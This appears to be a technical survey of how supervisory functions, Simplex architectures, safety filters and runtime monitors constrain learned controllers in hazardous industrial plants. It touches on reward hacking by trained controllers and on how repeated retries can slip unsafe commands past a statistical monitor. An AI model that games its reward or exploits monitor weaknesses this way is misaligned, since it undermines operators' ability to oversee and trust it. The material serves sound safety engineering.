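# Supervisory functions that monitor and override AI controllers in safety-critical industrial plants

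## Learned controllers in industrial plants and the functions that supervise them

A supervisory function in an industrial plant is separate from the controller. It monitors the controller or the plant, and can limit, replace or stop the controller. The principle is older than the computer. A spring-loaded relief valve on a boiler, for example, opens at its set pressure regardless of what the other machinery is doing. Supervision has become more important because engineers have started to use learned controllers on real equipment. The behaviour of these controllers comes from training on data or in a simulator, not from rules that an engineer wrote. A learned controller can run a plant more cheaply or more steadily than a conventional one, but nobody can fully specify it or test it in every condition it may meet. The argument for using it on hazardous equipment therefore depends mostly on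 the safeguards around it.

### The feedback loop and the layers of a plant

A feedback loop controls the temperature of a hot-water tank that heats a factory. A thermometer, the sensor, measures the water temperature. A controller compares the reading with a target, such as 70 °C, and sends a command to the boiler's gas valve. The valve is the actuator, the device that acts on the plant, which here means the tank with its boiler and pipes. More gas warms the water, the thermometer registers the change, and the controller compares the new reading with the target. A large industrial plant runs many such loops at once.

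The usual controller in such a loop is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which computes its command from the present error, the error added up over time, and how fast the error is changing. A slower layer above these loops sets their targets. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) covers research on learned controllers at both levels. In the upper layer, the learned controller chooses the 70 °C target and leaves the valve to a PID loop. Process engineers often call this upper layer "supervisory control", which is confusing here because the layer steers the plant but does not protect it.

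*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes further layers of protection in order. Basic control keeps the plant in its normal range. If a variable strays, an alarm calls an operator, who has to find the cause and act. If the operator fails, an automatic protection system with its own sensors, logic and valves forces the plant into a safe condition. These three layers exist to prevent an accident. The last two limit the damage through physical containment, such as a wall around a storage tank to hold a spill, and finally the emergency services.

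The automatic layer uses trips and interlocks. A trip is a protective shutdown that acts once a variable has passed a set limit. An interlock prevents a dangerous action, for instance by keeping a feed valve shut while the stirrer is off. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an interlock normally resets itself when the condition clears, while a trip should stay tripped unless somebody has justified an automatic reset.

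HSE also caps the reliability credited to an ordinary control system at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. It puts the failure rate for operators responding to alarms at about one in ten, and one in a hundred is the best that exceptional care with alarms and training may achieve. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore holds any alarm credited with more than a tenfold cut in risk to the same standard as automatic protection. That standard uses safety integrity levels to grade how reliably a function must work.

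Under the HSE guidance, a risk assessment should treat control system failure as something that can start an accident, and give the control system no credit for preventing accidents. The safety case for a well-designed plant therefore already assumes that the controller will fail, which makes it conceivable to install one that nobody fully understands. But the accident rate still depends on how often the controller fails. Suppose the protection system fails on one demand in a hundred. A controller that fails dangerously once in eleven years then causes an accident about once in 1,100 years, while one that fails dangerously every year causes an accident about once a century with the same protection.

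### How training produces a controller

Most learned controllers for plants are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A policy, usually a neural network that turns readings into commands, runs a simulated plant. At each step the simulator returns the plant's new state and a score, called the reward. A training program adjusts the policy's parameters to make commands that lead to high rewards more likely, and repeats the process a very large number of times.

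Bloor and colleagues write the goal in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. With x for the state of the plant, u for the command and φ for the cost of one step, training looks for the policy that minimises

E[φ(x₀, u₀, x₁) + φ(x₁, u₁, x₂) + …], subject to P[xₜ within limits] ≥ 1 − δ at every step t.

E is the average over all the random events that may affect the plant, and δ is the designer's maximum tolerated probability of leaving the limits. If δ is zero, the limits are absolute. In practice, few controllers keep this constraint in its original form. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that designers mostly turn hard limits into penalties inside the reward. A controller may then learn to let a tank overheat slightly if doing so saves enough gas. Methods that treat constraints separately usually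 satisfy them only on average, which Bloor and colleagues call "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, followed one such controller from the simulator into a real plant, the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has two gas-burning units that produce both heat and electricity, a boiler and two heat stores. Every three minutes, the learned controller chose which units should run, at which of two settings, and whether to fill or empty the main store. Its reward combined the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for wrong temperatures, frequent starts and short runs. The simulator was good by the standards of the field. Over a two-day check, its energy totals came within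 6% of the measured totals for electricity and 5% for gas.

| | Simulator, 90 days: rules | Simulator, 90 days: learned | Real plant, 3 days: rules | Real plant, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run of the heat-and-power units (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

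In the simulator, the learned controller did better than the existing rules on cost, temperature and efficiency and worse only on wear, but on the real network it did worse on all four. The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the small differences in cost and wear mean little. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because it was three times that of the rules. The learned controller also ran the plant in a way no engineer would have chosen, leaving one heat-and-power unit off permanently and repeatedly switching the main store between filling and emptying.

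### Why testing cannot settle the matter

With conventional control software, one engineer writes down what the program must do, another codes it, and a third tests the code against the requirement. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) lists what goes wrong when the function comes from training instead, starting with the absence of a specification. A reward scores results, but it does not define the right command for a given state. A tester can check that the tank stayed below 85 °C, but has no written requirement for checking whether the controller should have lit the boiler at 3.15.

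Adequate test coverage is also hard to achieve. Ten sensors with ten distinguishable levels each give ten billion combinations, even without considering the order in which they occur. Testing on the running plant would take too long. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. That rate is the modest figure HSE allows for an ordinary control system. A simulator can produce those hours quickly, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator, and Darmstadt shows that even a calibrated simulator can be badly misleading.

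A learned controller may also receive inputs unlike anything in its training data. ISO/IEC warns that a model can overemphasise common data at the expense of extreme and critical conditions, which are where a hazardous plant needs its controller most. Inputs also change over time. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) lists drifting data, missing data, outliers, deliberate attacks and changes to the surrounding software among the problems that arise only after installation. At Darmstadt, Lademann and colleagues expect that worn equipment, added components or a new electricity tariff may each require retraining. Because retraining changes the controller, evidence collected on the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

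The reward may miss what the designer wanted. If it depends only on the temperature at one sensor near the top of the tank, training may find commands that keep this sensor warm and let the rest of the tank go cold. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) describes the general problem in industrial work, where training can exploit features of the simulator or the reward that nobody foresaw. Engineers call this reward hacking. TR 5469 has a separate clause on it under risk factors, according to the contents list of Standards Australia's identical national edition, *SA TR ISO/IEC 5469:2024* (2024).

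Learned controllers are much harder to assure than ordinary software, although both can have bugs. A PID controller has three adjustable numbers and a long-established theory of when its loop is stable, while standard reinforcement learning offers no such guarantee. Some learned functions are easier to assure than others. ISO/IEC puts a model in its most tractable class if developers can build and review it under existing safety standards, which is plausible where the science behind the model is well understood. That is rarely the case for large neural networks.

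### What a monitor can watch

The monitor is the part of a supervisory function that decides whether something is wrong. It can check four things: the controller's inputs, its internals, its commands, and the state of the plant.

Basic checks on the inputs test whether each reading has the right format, a possible value and an intact signal. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, place an "input guard" that does this in front of their models. More ambitious checks ask whether the plant is still in the conditions the controller was meant for, or whether the readings resemble the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, rightly treat these as separate questions. Their own application is a network that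 finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, but the distinction also applies to plants, because a plant can be well inside its intended conditions and still produce a combination of readings absent from the training data. They also stress that unfamiliarity is a rough guide to error, since a model may handle a strange input correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

A monitor can look for unusual patterns of activity inside the neural network, which can reveal trouble before the controller issues a bad command. However, engineers cannot write a safety rule about the value of a neuron, so the monitor has to learn statistical patterns, and it then needs assurance too.

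Commands are much easier to check. A few lines of code can test whether a valve command is within its permitted range and is not changing too fast. But a permitted command may be wrong for the current state of the plant. For example, opening a valve to 80% may be correct when a reactor is cold but disastrous when it is hot.

The remaining option is to monitor the plant's state, meaning its temperatures, pressures and levels. This kind of monitor works without identifying the cause of a problem, and engineers can set its limits from a hazard analysis. Dario and colleagues consider this traditional approach effective wherever the state is measurable and the hazards are known. Most process plants meet these conditions well, but aircraft cameras do not. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues for monitoring meaningful states instead of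 opaque neural activity, because formal proof can then focus on the conditions for safe operation. However, a state monitor reacts only after the plant's state has begun to change, and if it shares a thermometer with the controller, drift in that thermometer gives both a false reading.

The safety argument for an industrial plant should therefore rest on the state monitor. The other three monitors give earlier but less reliable warnings, and every false alarm stops the plant from using the learned controller its owners paid for.

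### What a supervisory function can do

The mildest response is to clamp a command, limiting it to a fixed range before it reaches the actuator. A supervisory function can also correct the command based on the plant's current state; a safety filter does this with the smallest change that restores safety. The function can instead hand over to a simpler, better understood backup controller. It can also ramp the plant down, reducing power or feed at a rate the equipment tolerates, or trip the plant. Each successive response generally reduces production more and leaves less to the learned controller.

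The Darmstadt network uses more than one of these. It restricts the available commands so that each run of the heat-and-power units lasts at least three hours. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer store leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, the building's automation system hands control back to the old rules, and the learned controller resumes automatically when the temperature returns to the range. This is reasonable in a heating network, but in a chemical reactor the learned controller could push the plant past the same limit each time it resumed, so HSE's preference for trips that stay tripped looks wiser there.

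### The three patterns of TR 5469

TR 5469 arranges these elements into three architectural patterns. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) uses the draft of TR 5469 to explain when each pattern applies.

The first is a backup designed without AI, together with a mechanism that detects unsafe conditions and switches to it. The backup may perform worse than the learned controller, and may be only a "fail-safe null action", such as cutting the power. This pattern suits plants with a trustworthy conventional controller. Most plants had one before anyone considered a learned replacement, so the pattern is the natural first choice. It works only if the switch happens while the plant is in what engineers call the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep the plant within its limits.

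In the second pattern, a supervision function restricts the learned controller to a safe subset of actions. The designers work out this subset in advance, or the function computes it as the plant runs. This pattern applies where engineers know the limits well enough to write them down. The learned controller still chooses the actions, so the plant keeps most of the benefit of using it, but a mistake in the limits affects the plant directly.

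Redundant models with voting are for cases where neither a backup nor a safe subset is available. Several models compute an answer, and a voter takes the majority or, for a continuous command, perhaps the median. This is the weakest of the three methods for plant control. Models trained in the same simulator share the same errors and can produce the same wrong command. This is an instance of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. HSE's guidance describes the same problem with identical control processors that check one another. Egawa and Mariani propose diversity, with separate teams, training data, problem formulations, hardware and sensors. Voting makes more sense for image recognition, where no conventional method can replace the network, than for holding a temperature.

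A design can combine all three. Myklebust and colleagues draw an arrangement from TR 5469 in which the models' outputs pass through a vote, then limiting logic, and then a switch that a supervisory component can set to the backup. Flehmig and colleagues consider the combination for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Two learned models estimate the rate of a leak and forecast where the gas will spread, a separate monitor checks them, and operators decide what to do with the forecast. The operators also take the place of a technical backup, because the models have no part in the emergency shutdown. Conventional logic closes the valves when hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air.

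That separation puts the hydrogen models at TR 5469's "usage level D", the least demanding of six, which covers AI that is outside the safety function and has no effect on it. A learned controller that runs the plant seldom qualifies for this level. ISO/IEC's example for the next level up, C, is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, and a controller does this whenever it runs the plant closer to a limit. TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still listed its intended successor, TS 22440, as under development.

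### Safe states and the time available

Every response above aims at a safe state, a condition in which the plant can stay without causing harm. For the hot-water tank, this simply means closing the gas valve and letting the water cool. The response works only if the supervisory function can bring the plant to that state in time.

Process safety time is the measure. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does nothing. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it by a simple division:

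process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

This version measures time from the alarm, which comes later than the starting point in the definition. A note published by InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, also measures from the point where protection acts, because the time the fault began may be unknown. Engineers who compare figures need to know which starting point each one uses.

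Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a distillation column in the design of a para-xylene plant. In one simulated fault, they shut off the refrigerant to a condenser and tracked the temperature at the outlet of a gas compressor, which normally runs at 62 °C. The alarm was set at 80 °C, and the equipment's limit was 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 4 °C a minute, for example, the formula would give ten minutes. In this fault and two others they studied, the time available was well short of the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for an operator's response. An alarm therefore could not count as protection in any of the three, and automatic equipment had to provide it.

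The same arithmetic applies to monitors that report to a human supervisor and to automatic ones. By a common rule of thumb, a safety function should finish its work within half the process safety time, though the InstMC note treats that fraction as a judgement that needs support. In the ten-minute example, this leaves five minutes to detect the problem, decide on a response and move the valve. A monitor that ran only when the controller issued a new command, every three minutes as at Darmstadt, could take more than half of that time to detect anything.

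### Plants that cannot safely do nothing

The "null action" in TR 5469's first pattern assumes that a plant left alone becomes harmless. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as isolating a vessel or removing its power, from active ones that must continue as long as the danger lasts, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops a reaction. Exothermic reactions often need active protection. The heat they give off speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, so the batch must be cooled and stirred throughout. If the stirrer loses its blades, cooling gets worse and the reaction may run away. A shaft-speed monitor would miss this fault because the bare shaft keeps turning; HSE recommends measuring torque.

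Some materials are dangerous even with no process running. *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences*, by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs a 2017 accident at Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. The plant stored organic peroxides, which decompose and catch fire unless they stay cold. Arkema halted production on August 25 as Hurricane Harvey approached. The site had refrigerated warehouses with redundant cooling, emergency generators, liquid nitrogen and refrigerated trailers, but flooding disabled all of them. The first trailer caught fire six days after production stopped, and more than 350,000 pounds of peroxide burned over several days. No learned controller was involved, but the accident is a hard test case for any backup. HSE counts the power, cooling water and other supplies that an active safeguard needs as parts of the safeguard.

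## The Simplex architecture and safety filters

Most designs that switch a plant from a learned controller to a backup descend from Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the first half of the 1990s. They were originally trying to solve the problem of old factory software that nobody dared to change. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department found a way to improve yield and quality and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager talked management out of adopting it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had stopped the whole process.

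Critical systems of the time usually ran copies of one program on several computers and took the majority output. The copies share every design error. Voting also blocks improvement, because an upgrade on a minority of the computers has no effect, while a faulty upgrade on the majority brings the system down. Sha and colleagues let the programs differ instead. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the plant within the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. The better-performing controller can then run the plant while a dependable one stands by.

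Sha and colleagues demonstrated the Simplex architecture on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

### The parts of Simplex

Simplex has the same structure as TR 5469's first pattern. It does not require trust in the advanced controller, which may be new software, a human operator or a learned controller. Engineers verify that the backup controller keeps the plant safe starting from any state in a known range. A decision module, which contains the monitor, chooses which controller's command reaches the actuators, so it needs verification as much as the backup does.

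Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Bubble sort is slow, but simple enough to prove correct. If a faster program is too complicated to verify, a small checker can let it rearrange the items without adding, deleting or altering any, and then confirm in one pass that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct. Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity", which was also the title of a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes Simplex more broadly as a technique for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

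A plant is harder to supervise than a sorting program because there is often no quick test of whether a valve command is right. Sha's decision module therefore rejects any command that could take the plant beyond the states the backup can stabilise, and accepts all others without proof that they are right. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight control software is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle.

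The Simplex safety argument fails if a fault in the advanced controller can spread. The untrusted software must not be able to overwrite the backup's memory, use up its computing time or reach the actuators by another route. In the 1995 design, a separate safety unit therefore handles all communication between the untrusted software and the rest of the system.

### The recoverable set

A limit such as 120 °C divides a plant's states into permitted and forbidden ones, but a decision module that waits until the plant reaches the limit acts too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on Simplex and related designs, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is still permitted, but no brake can stop it in time.

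The recoverable set excludes such states. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) derives this set for a small rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover, moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a, stops within a distance of v²/2a. The recoverable set contains every state in which this distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The set depends on the backup controller, and better brakes would enlarge it.

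Few plants have such a simple formula. If linear equations describe the plant well near its operating point, engineers can use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises while the backup is in control. Let x be the list of deviations from the target, for example 3 °C too hot and 0.2 bar too high. A common choice is

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where P is a matrix of weights that makes V zero at the target and positive everywhere else. With two variables, V is a weighted sum of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and the states with V(x) ≤ c form an ellipse around the target. Since V never rises under the backup, a plant that starts inside the ellipse stays inside. Engineers choose the largest c for which the whole ellipse lies within the plant's limits and within the range where the actuators can deliver what the backup commands. That ellipse is a recoverable set.

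Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. Under their backup controller, the function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² keeps falling. If the actuator is strong enough, every state with V ≤ 1 is recoverable. These states form an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some of the other 31% is recoverable too, but this function cannot prove it.

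A falling V also leaves open how long recovery takes. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, require V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction r at every step:

V(next step) ≤ (1 − r) V(now).

With r = 0.1, for example, V halves in about seven steps. They derive r from a recovery deadline, then search for the backup and the matrix P that meet that deadline over the largest possible region.

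The switching rule follows from the recoverable set. The decision module checks the plant at intervals and hands control to the backup if any allowed command could take the plant out of the set before the next check. This worst-case rule does not depend on what the learned controller will do. A less cautious rule simulates only the command the learned controller has proposed and switches if the predicted state lies outside the set. This rule gives the learned controller more freedom but needs an accurate plant model at run time.

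### Illustration: a heated vessel with a switch

The figures in this example are invented. A vessel must stay below 120 °C, and at full power its heater warms the contents by 2 °C per second. The backup turns the heat off by closing a steam valve. Sampling the temperature, computing the decision and moving the valve take up to 4 seconds in total, and the thermometer may read 1 °C too low. The temperature can rise by 2 × 4 = 8 °C during the delay, so the monitor must switch by the time the reading reaches

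120 − 8 − 1 = 111 °C.

At that reading, the true temperature may be 112 °C, and it would then reach 120 °C in 4 seconds. This leaves no slack, so a real design would switch earlier. One rule of thumb is that a safety function should finish within half the process safety time. Following it doubles the allowance for delay to 16 °C and lowers the threshold to 103 °C.

The calculation also assumes that heating stops when the valve closes. If heat stored in the steam jacket warmed the contents by another 5 °C, the original threshold would have to fall from 111 to 106 °C. The recoverable set depends on everything that happens after the handover, including effects that later commands cannot reverse.

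### The same vessel with a safety filter

A switch leaves the learned controller in full control up to the threshold and then removes it entirely. A safety filter reduces its influence gradually. The designer defines a function h that is positive while the plant is safe and zero at the limit. For the vessel, h = 120 − T, where T is the temperature. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but the smaller it is, the more slowly it may do so. As the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, the condition becomes

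dT/dt ≤ α(120 − T).

Suppose that α is 0.1 per second and the learned controller always commands full heat.

| Temperature (°C) | Margin h (°C) | Fastest heating allowed (°C/s) | What happens to a command for 2 °C/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 3.0 | passes unchanged |
| 100 | 20 | 2.0 | passes unchanged |
| 110 | 10 | 1.0 | cut to 1 °C/s |
| 115 | 5 | 0.5 | cut to 0.5 °C/s |
| 119 | 1 | 0.1 | cut to 0.1 °C/s |

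The vessel takes about 7 seconds to warm from 100 to 110 °C, compared with 5 seconds at full heat, and another 7 seconds to reach 115 °C. It keeps approaching 120 °C but never reaches it. A fixed clamp at 1 °C per second would slow the heating even at 40 °C, where there is no danger, and would still let the vessel pass 120 °C.

Engineers call h a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the actuators can deliver at least one command that satisfies the condition. With several actuators, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

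The figures in the table assume that the actuator responds immediately and the thermometer is exact. The choice of α matters much more when these assumptions do not hold. With α = 0.5, the filter would allow full heating up to 116 °C, and with the earlier example's 4-second delay, its first reduction would take effect at 124 °C. With α = 0.1, the first reduction would take effect at 108 °C. This leaves some room, but the designer would still have to show that it is enough. One remedy is to apply the condition to the temperature predicted for when the command takes effect and to subtract the sensor error from the limit.

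Finding a valid h is usually the hard part. The simple margin works for the vessel because the heater directly sets how fast the temperature rises. It fails for a vehicle approaching a wall because braking changes the speed before it affects the distance. For a vehicle that can brake at one unit of deceleration, Hobbs and colleagues use h = 2d − v², where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed towards it. A reactor with a steam jacket has the same difficulty because the valve changes the jacket temperature first, so its barrier function would have to include the temperatures of both the jacket and the reactor.

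For slow processes that need smooth commands, a filter is the better first layer of supervision because it leaves the learned controller in control most of the time. But the filter relies on the process model at every step and can't provide an acceptable command if none exists, so a switch to a backup controller should serve as a second layer.

### Black-Box Simplex

The verified backup is often the hardest part of Simplex to obtain. A standard calculation produces one for a plant with linear equations and linear limits, but there is no direct method for other plants. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use Simplex without a verified backup.

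At each step, the learned controller proposes one command, and an unverified backup controller extends it into a sequence that should bring the plant to a state where it can remain. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. It accepts the sequence if the plant stays within its limits throughout and would still do so if the last command were repeated forever. It then stores the sequence and sends the first command to the plant. Otherwise, it continues with the last sequence it accepted. The plant therefore always has a checked plan to fall back on, even if the backup produces an unusable sequence or the check takes too long.

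Mehmood and colleagues prove that this keeps the plant safe if it starts with such a plan and the decision module never accepts a bad one. They also prove that the learned controller keeps full control as long as its commands are recoverable and both the backup and the decision module are optimal. They tested the design in simulations of robots crossing a circle and of groups of F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks. In one scenario with 15 aircraft, two collided under the networks alone. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed the circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

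Black-Box Simplex does not require the proof made in advance, but it needs more computation and relies more heavily on the plant model. It also needs a way to end each sequence safely. Robots can stop and aircraft can circle, but an exothermic batch cannot end safely unless its cooling keeps working.

### Neural Simplex

In the traditional form of Simplex, the backup keeps control forever after a switch, so the plant permanently loses the learned controller's performance after a single mistake. Phan and colleagues use the time after a switch to retrain the learned controller. While the backup runs the plant, the learned controller keeps proposing commands, but they don't reach the actuators. A simulator predicts where each command would have taken the plant after one step, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken it outside the recoverable set. The decision module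 can later return control to the improved controller.

Their experiments on a simulated pendulum compared two ways of training a controller behind a safety check. In the first, the check replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command, and the controller was trained on the replacement. In the second, the controller was trained on its original command with a large penalty, and the backup was used only to end the run safely. They trained controllers with two standard algorithms for a million steps, then tested each from the same 1,000 random starting states. Controllers trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every test run, while those trained with penalties never did. The replacements probably kept the controller's mistakes out of the training data. Plant controllers trained behind a safety filter are likely to have the same problem.

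Phan and colleagues also applied Neural Simplex to a rover in an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas. In this design, the learned controller changes as it is retrained during operation. The safety proof still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the learned controller, but the old version's operating record does not carry over to the new one. For a hazardous plant, it would be wiser to retrain offline and install each new version deliberately.

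### Barrier-based Simplex

Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, reduce the cost of each check. Before operation they compute a barrier certificate for the backup, a function h that is positive only in recoverable states. During operation the decision module needs to know whether h will still be positive one time step later. It extrapolates from the present value of h and its rates of change:

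ĥ = h + ηh′ + η²h″/2 + …,

where η is the length of the step, h′ is how fast h is changing and h″ is how fast h′ is changing. The module subtracts λ, the largest possible error of this estimate. It switches to the backup if ĥ − λ is zero or less, or if the plant is close enough to an operating limit to cross it within one step. This needs far less computation than a full search of the states the plant could reach.

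The test system was a microgrid, a local electricity network with up to three sources such as solar panels and batteries, simulated on an industry-standard power simulator. A neural network regulated the voltage of a solar inverter, with a conventional proportional controller as the backup. Damare and colleagues report that the switching rule was not overly conservative and kept the system safe even when they fed the neural network inputs designed to make it fail.

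This variant is less general. One of its two methods for finding h applies only to polynomial equations. The tests also excluded runs in which a battery switched from charging to discharging, because the switch changes the plant's equations. Many industrial plants change mode like this, for example during start-up.

### RADICS

*RADICS*, by Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, adds a second monitor that estimates the learned controller's uncertainty, to give an earlier warning than a state monitor can. The decision module can then switch early if the plant is approaching danger and the controller's uncertainty is high.

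They tested RADICS on simulated traffic lights at four intersections. The learned controller had trained with 500 vehicles an hour entering on each of eight roads, and the backup was a fixed timer. After about 17 minutes of this traffic, the flow on seven of the roads fell to 100 vehicles an hour for 5 minutes, then returned to normal for another 20 minutes. The timer took over when the average speed fell below 4 metres per second, or when the second monitor predicted that it would.

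| Average speed (m/s) | Whole test | Normal traffic | Light traffic | Normal traffic again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.65 | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 |
| Learned controller only | 5.53 | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 |
| Learned controller, timer and plant monitor | 5.76 | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| RADICS (both monitors) | 5.94 | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 |

The learned controller unexpectedly failed when traffic became lighter. Over the whole test, RADICS was 5% faster than the timer, while the learned controller alone was slower. During the light traffic, however, the timer alone did better than RADICS, because RADICS lost speed before it switched.

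The second monitor ran a traffic simulation every 10 seconds, covering the next 100 seconds, and reported the average speed. The test is therefore evidence for forecasting, but it shows little about looking inside a neural network. Wheatman and colleagues also restrict the method to systems that no single decision can ruin. That might include a slow heating network, but it would exclude a reactor close to runaway.

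### Wrong plant models

Simplex, safety filters and all these variants depend on some description of how the plant behaves. If the example vessel were only partly full and heated at 3 °C per second, switching at a reading of 111 °C would let it reach 112 + 12 = 124 °C, even though every component worked as designed.

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses physical damage that can invalidate a Simplex design, such as a damaged wheel that adds friction to a cart carrying an inverted pendulum. A monitor estimates the difference between the plant's actual motion and the motion predicted by the model. If this difference exceeds a threshold, the decision logic switches to the backup, even if the plant is still well inside its recoverable set. The backup is a robust controller that tolerates a limited change in the plant. The proof requires known bounds on the change and a minimum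 time between failures, and it assumes that sensors and actuators never fail. It might therefore cover a heat exchanger that gradually clogs, but not a stuck valve or a drifting thermometer.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned controller that chooses both the command and the time until the next one. A supervisory function predicts the next state and substitutes a backup command if a critical variable would go too far. When the researchers varied the mass of simulated plants by up to 30% in either direction, performance worsened gradually, and the backup compensated for some of what the learned controller could not handle. They also tried a simulated drone for which their proof about the backup does not hold at the chosen time step. The learned controller flew it without intervention, which is encouraging about the controller but does not test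 the backup.

The simplest protection is to use the fastest credible heating rate in the calculation and to keep a separate trip that does not rely on the running model. Both measures reduce performance somewhat.

### Partly observed states

A decision module can check only what its sensors show. A vessel with one thermometer near the top may have a hot spot at the bottom. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what any supervisory function can achieve in this situation. Take two plant states that call for different safe decisions. Then

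ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1,

where ᾱ is the permitted probability of approving an unsafe command, β is the permitted probability of failing to approve a useful one, and δ measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If the readings are identical and ᾱ is 1%, β must be at least 99%, and the plant gets almost no use from its learned controller. If δ is 0.9, β can fall to 9%. More computing does not remove the limit. The plant needs better sensors, or a test signal that makes the two states look different.

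Wan and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of checking commands. Suppose a statistical test wrongly approves 5% of unsafe commands, and the controller proposes another command after each rejection. If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 40% after ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% after fifty. This can happen even if the controller isn't designed to defeat the test, because planners based on language models routinely generate several candidates and retry.

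Wan and colleagues calculate the whole set of approved commands before looking at any proposal, and control the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. The guarantee then holds for any learned controller, even if an operator replaces it during the run. However, the risk accumulates with each check. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of approving an unsafe set, a monitor that checks every second can guarantee only that the chance of a violation in a day is below about 9%. Wan and colleagues therefore prefer fixed rules for approving commands, combined with an estimate of the plant's state whose error bounds hold over the whole run.

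### Conservative switching

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, criticise popular switching rules for switching too late or unnecessarily. Many designs simulate the learned controller for a short time ahead and switch to the backup only if the simulation crosses a safety limit. This can be unsafe. In the vessel, a two-second lookahead would switch at 116 °C, and the 4-second delay would carry the temperature to 124 °C. Switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can be unnecessary, since the learned controller may already be turning back when the backup takes over.

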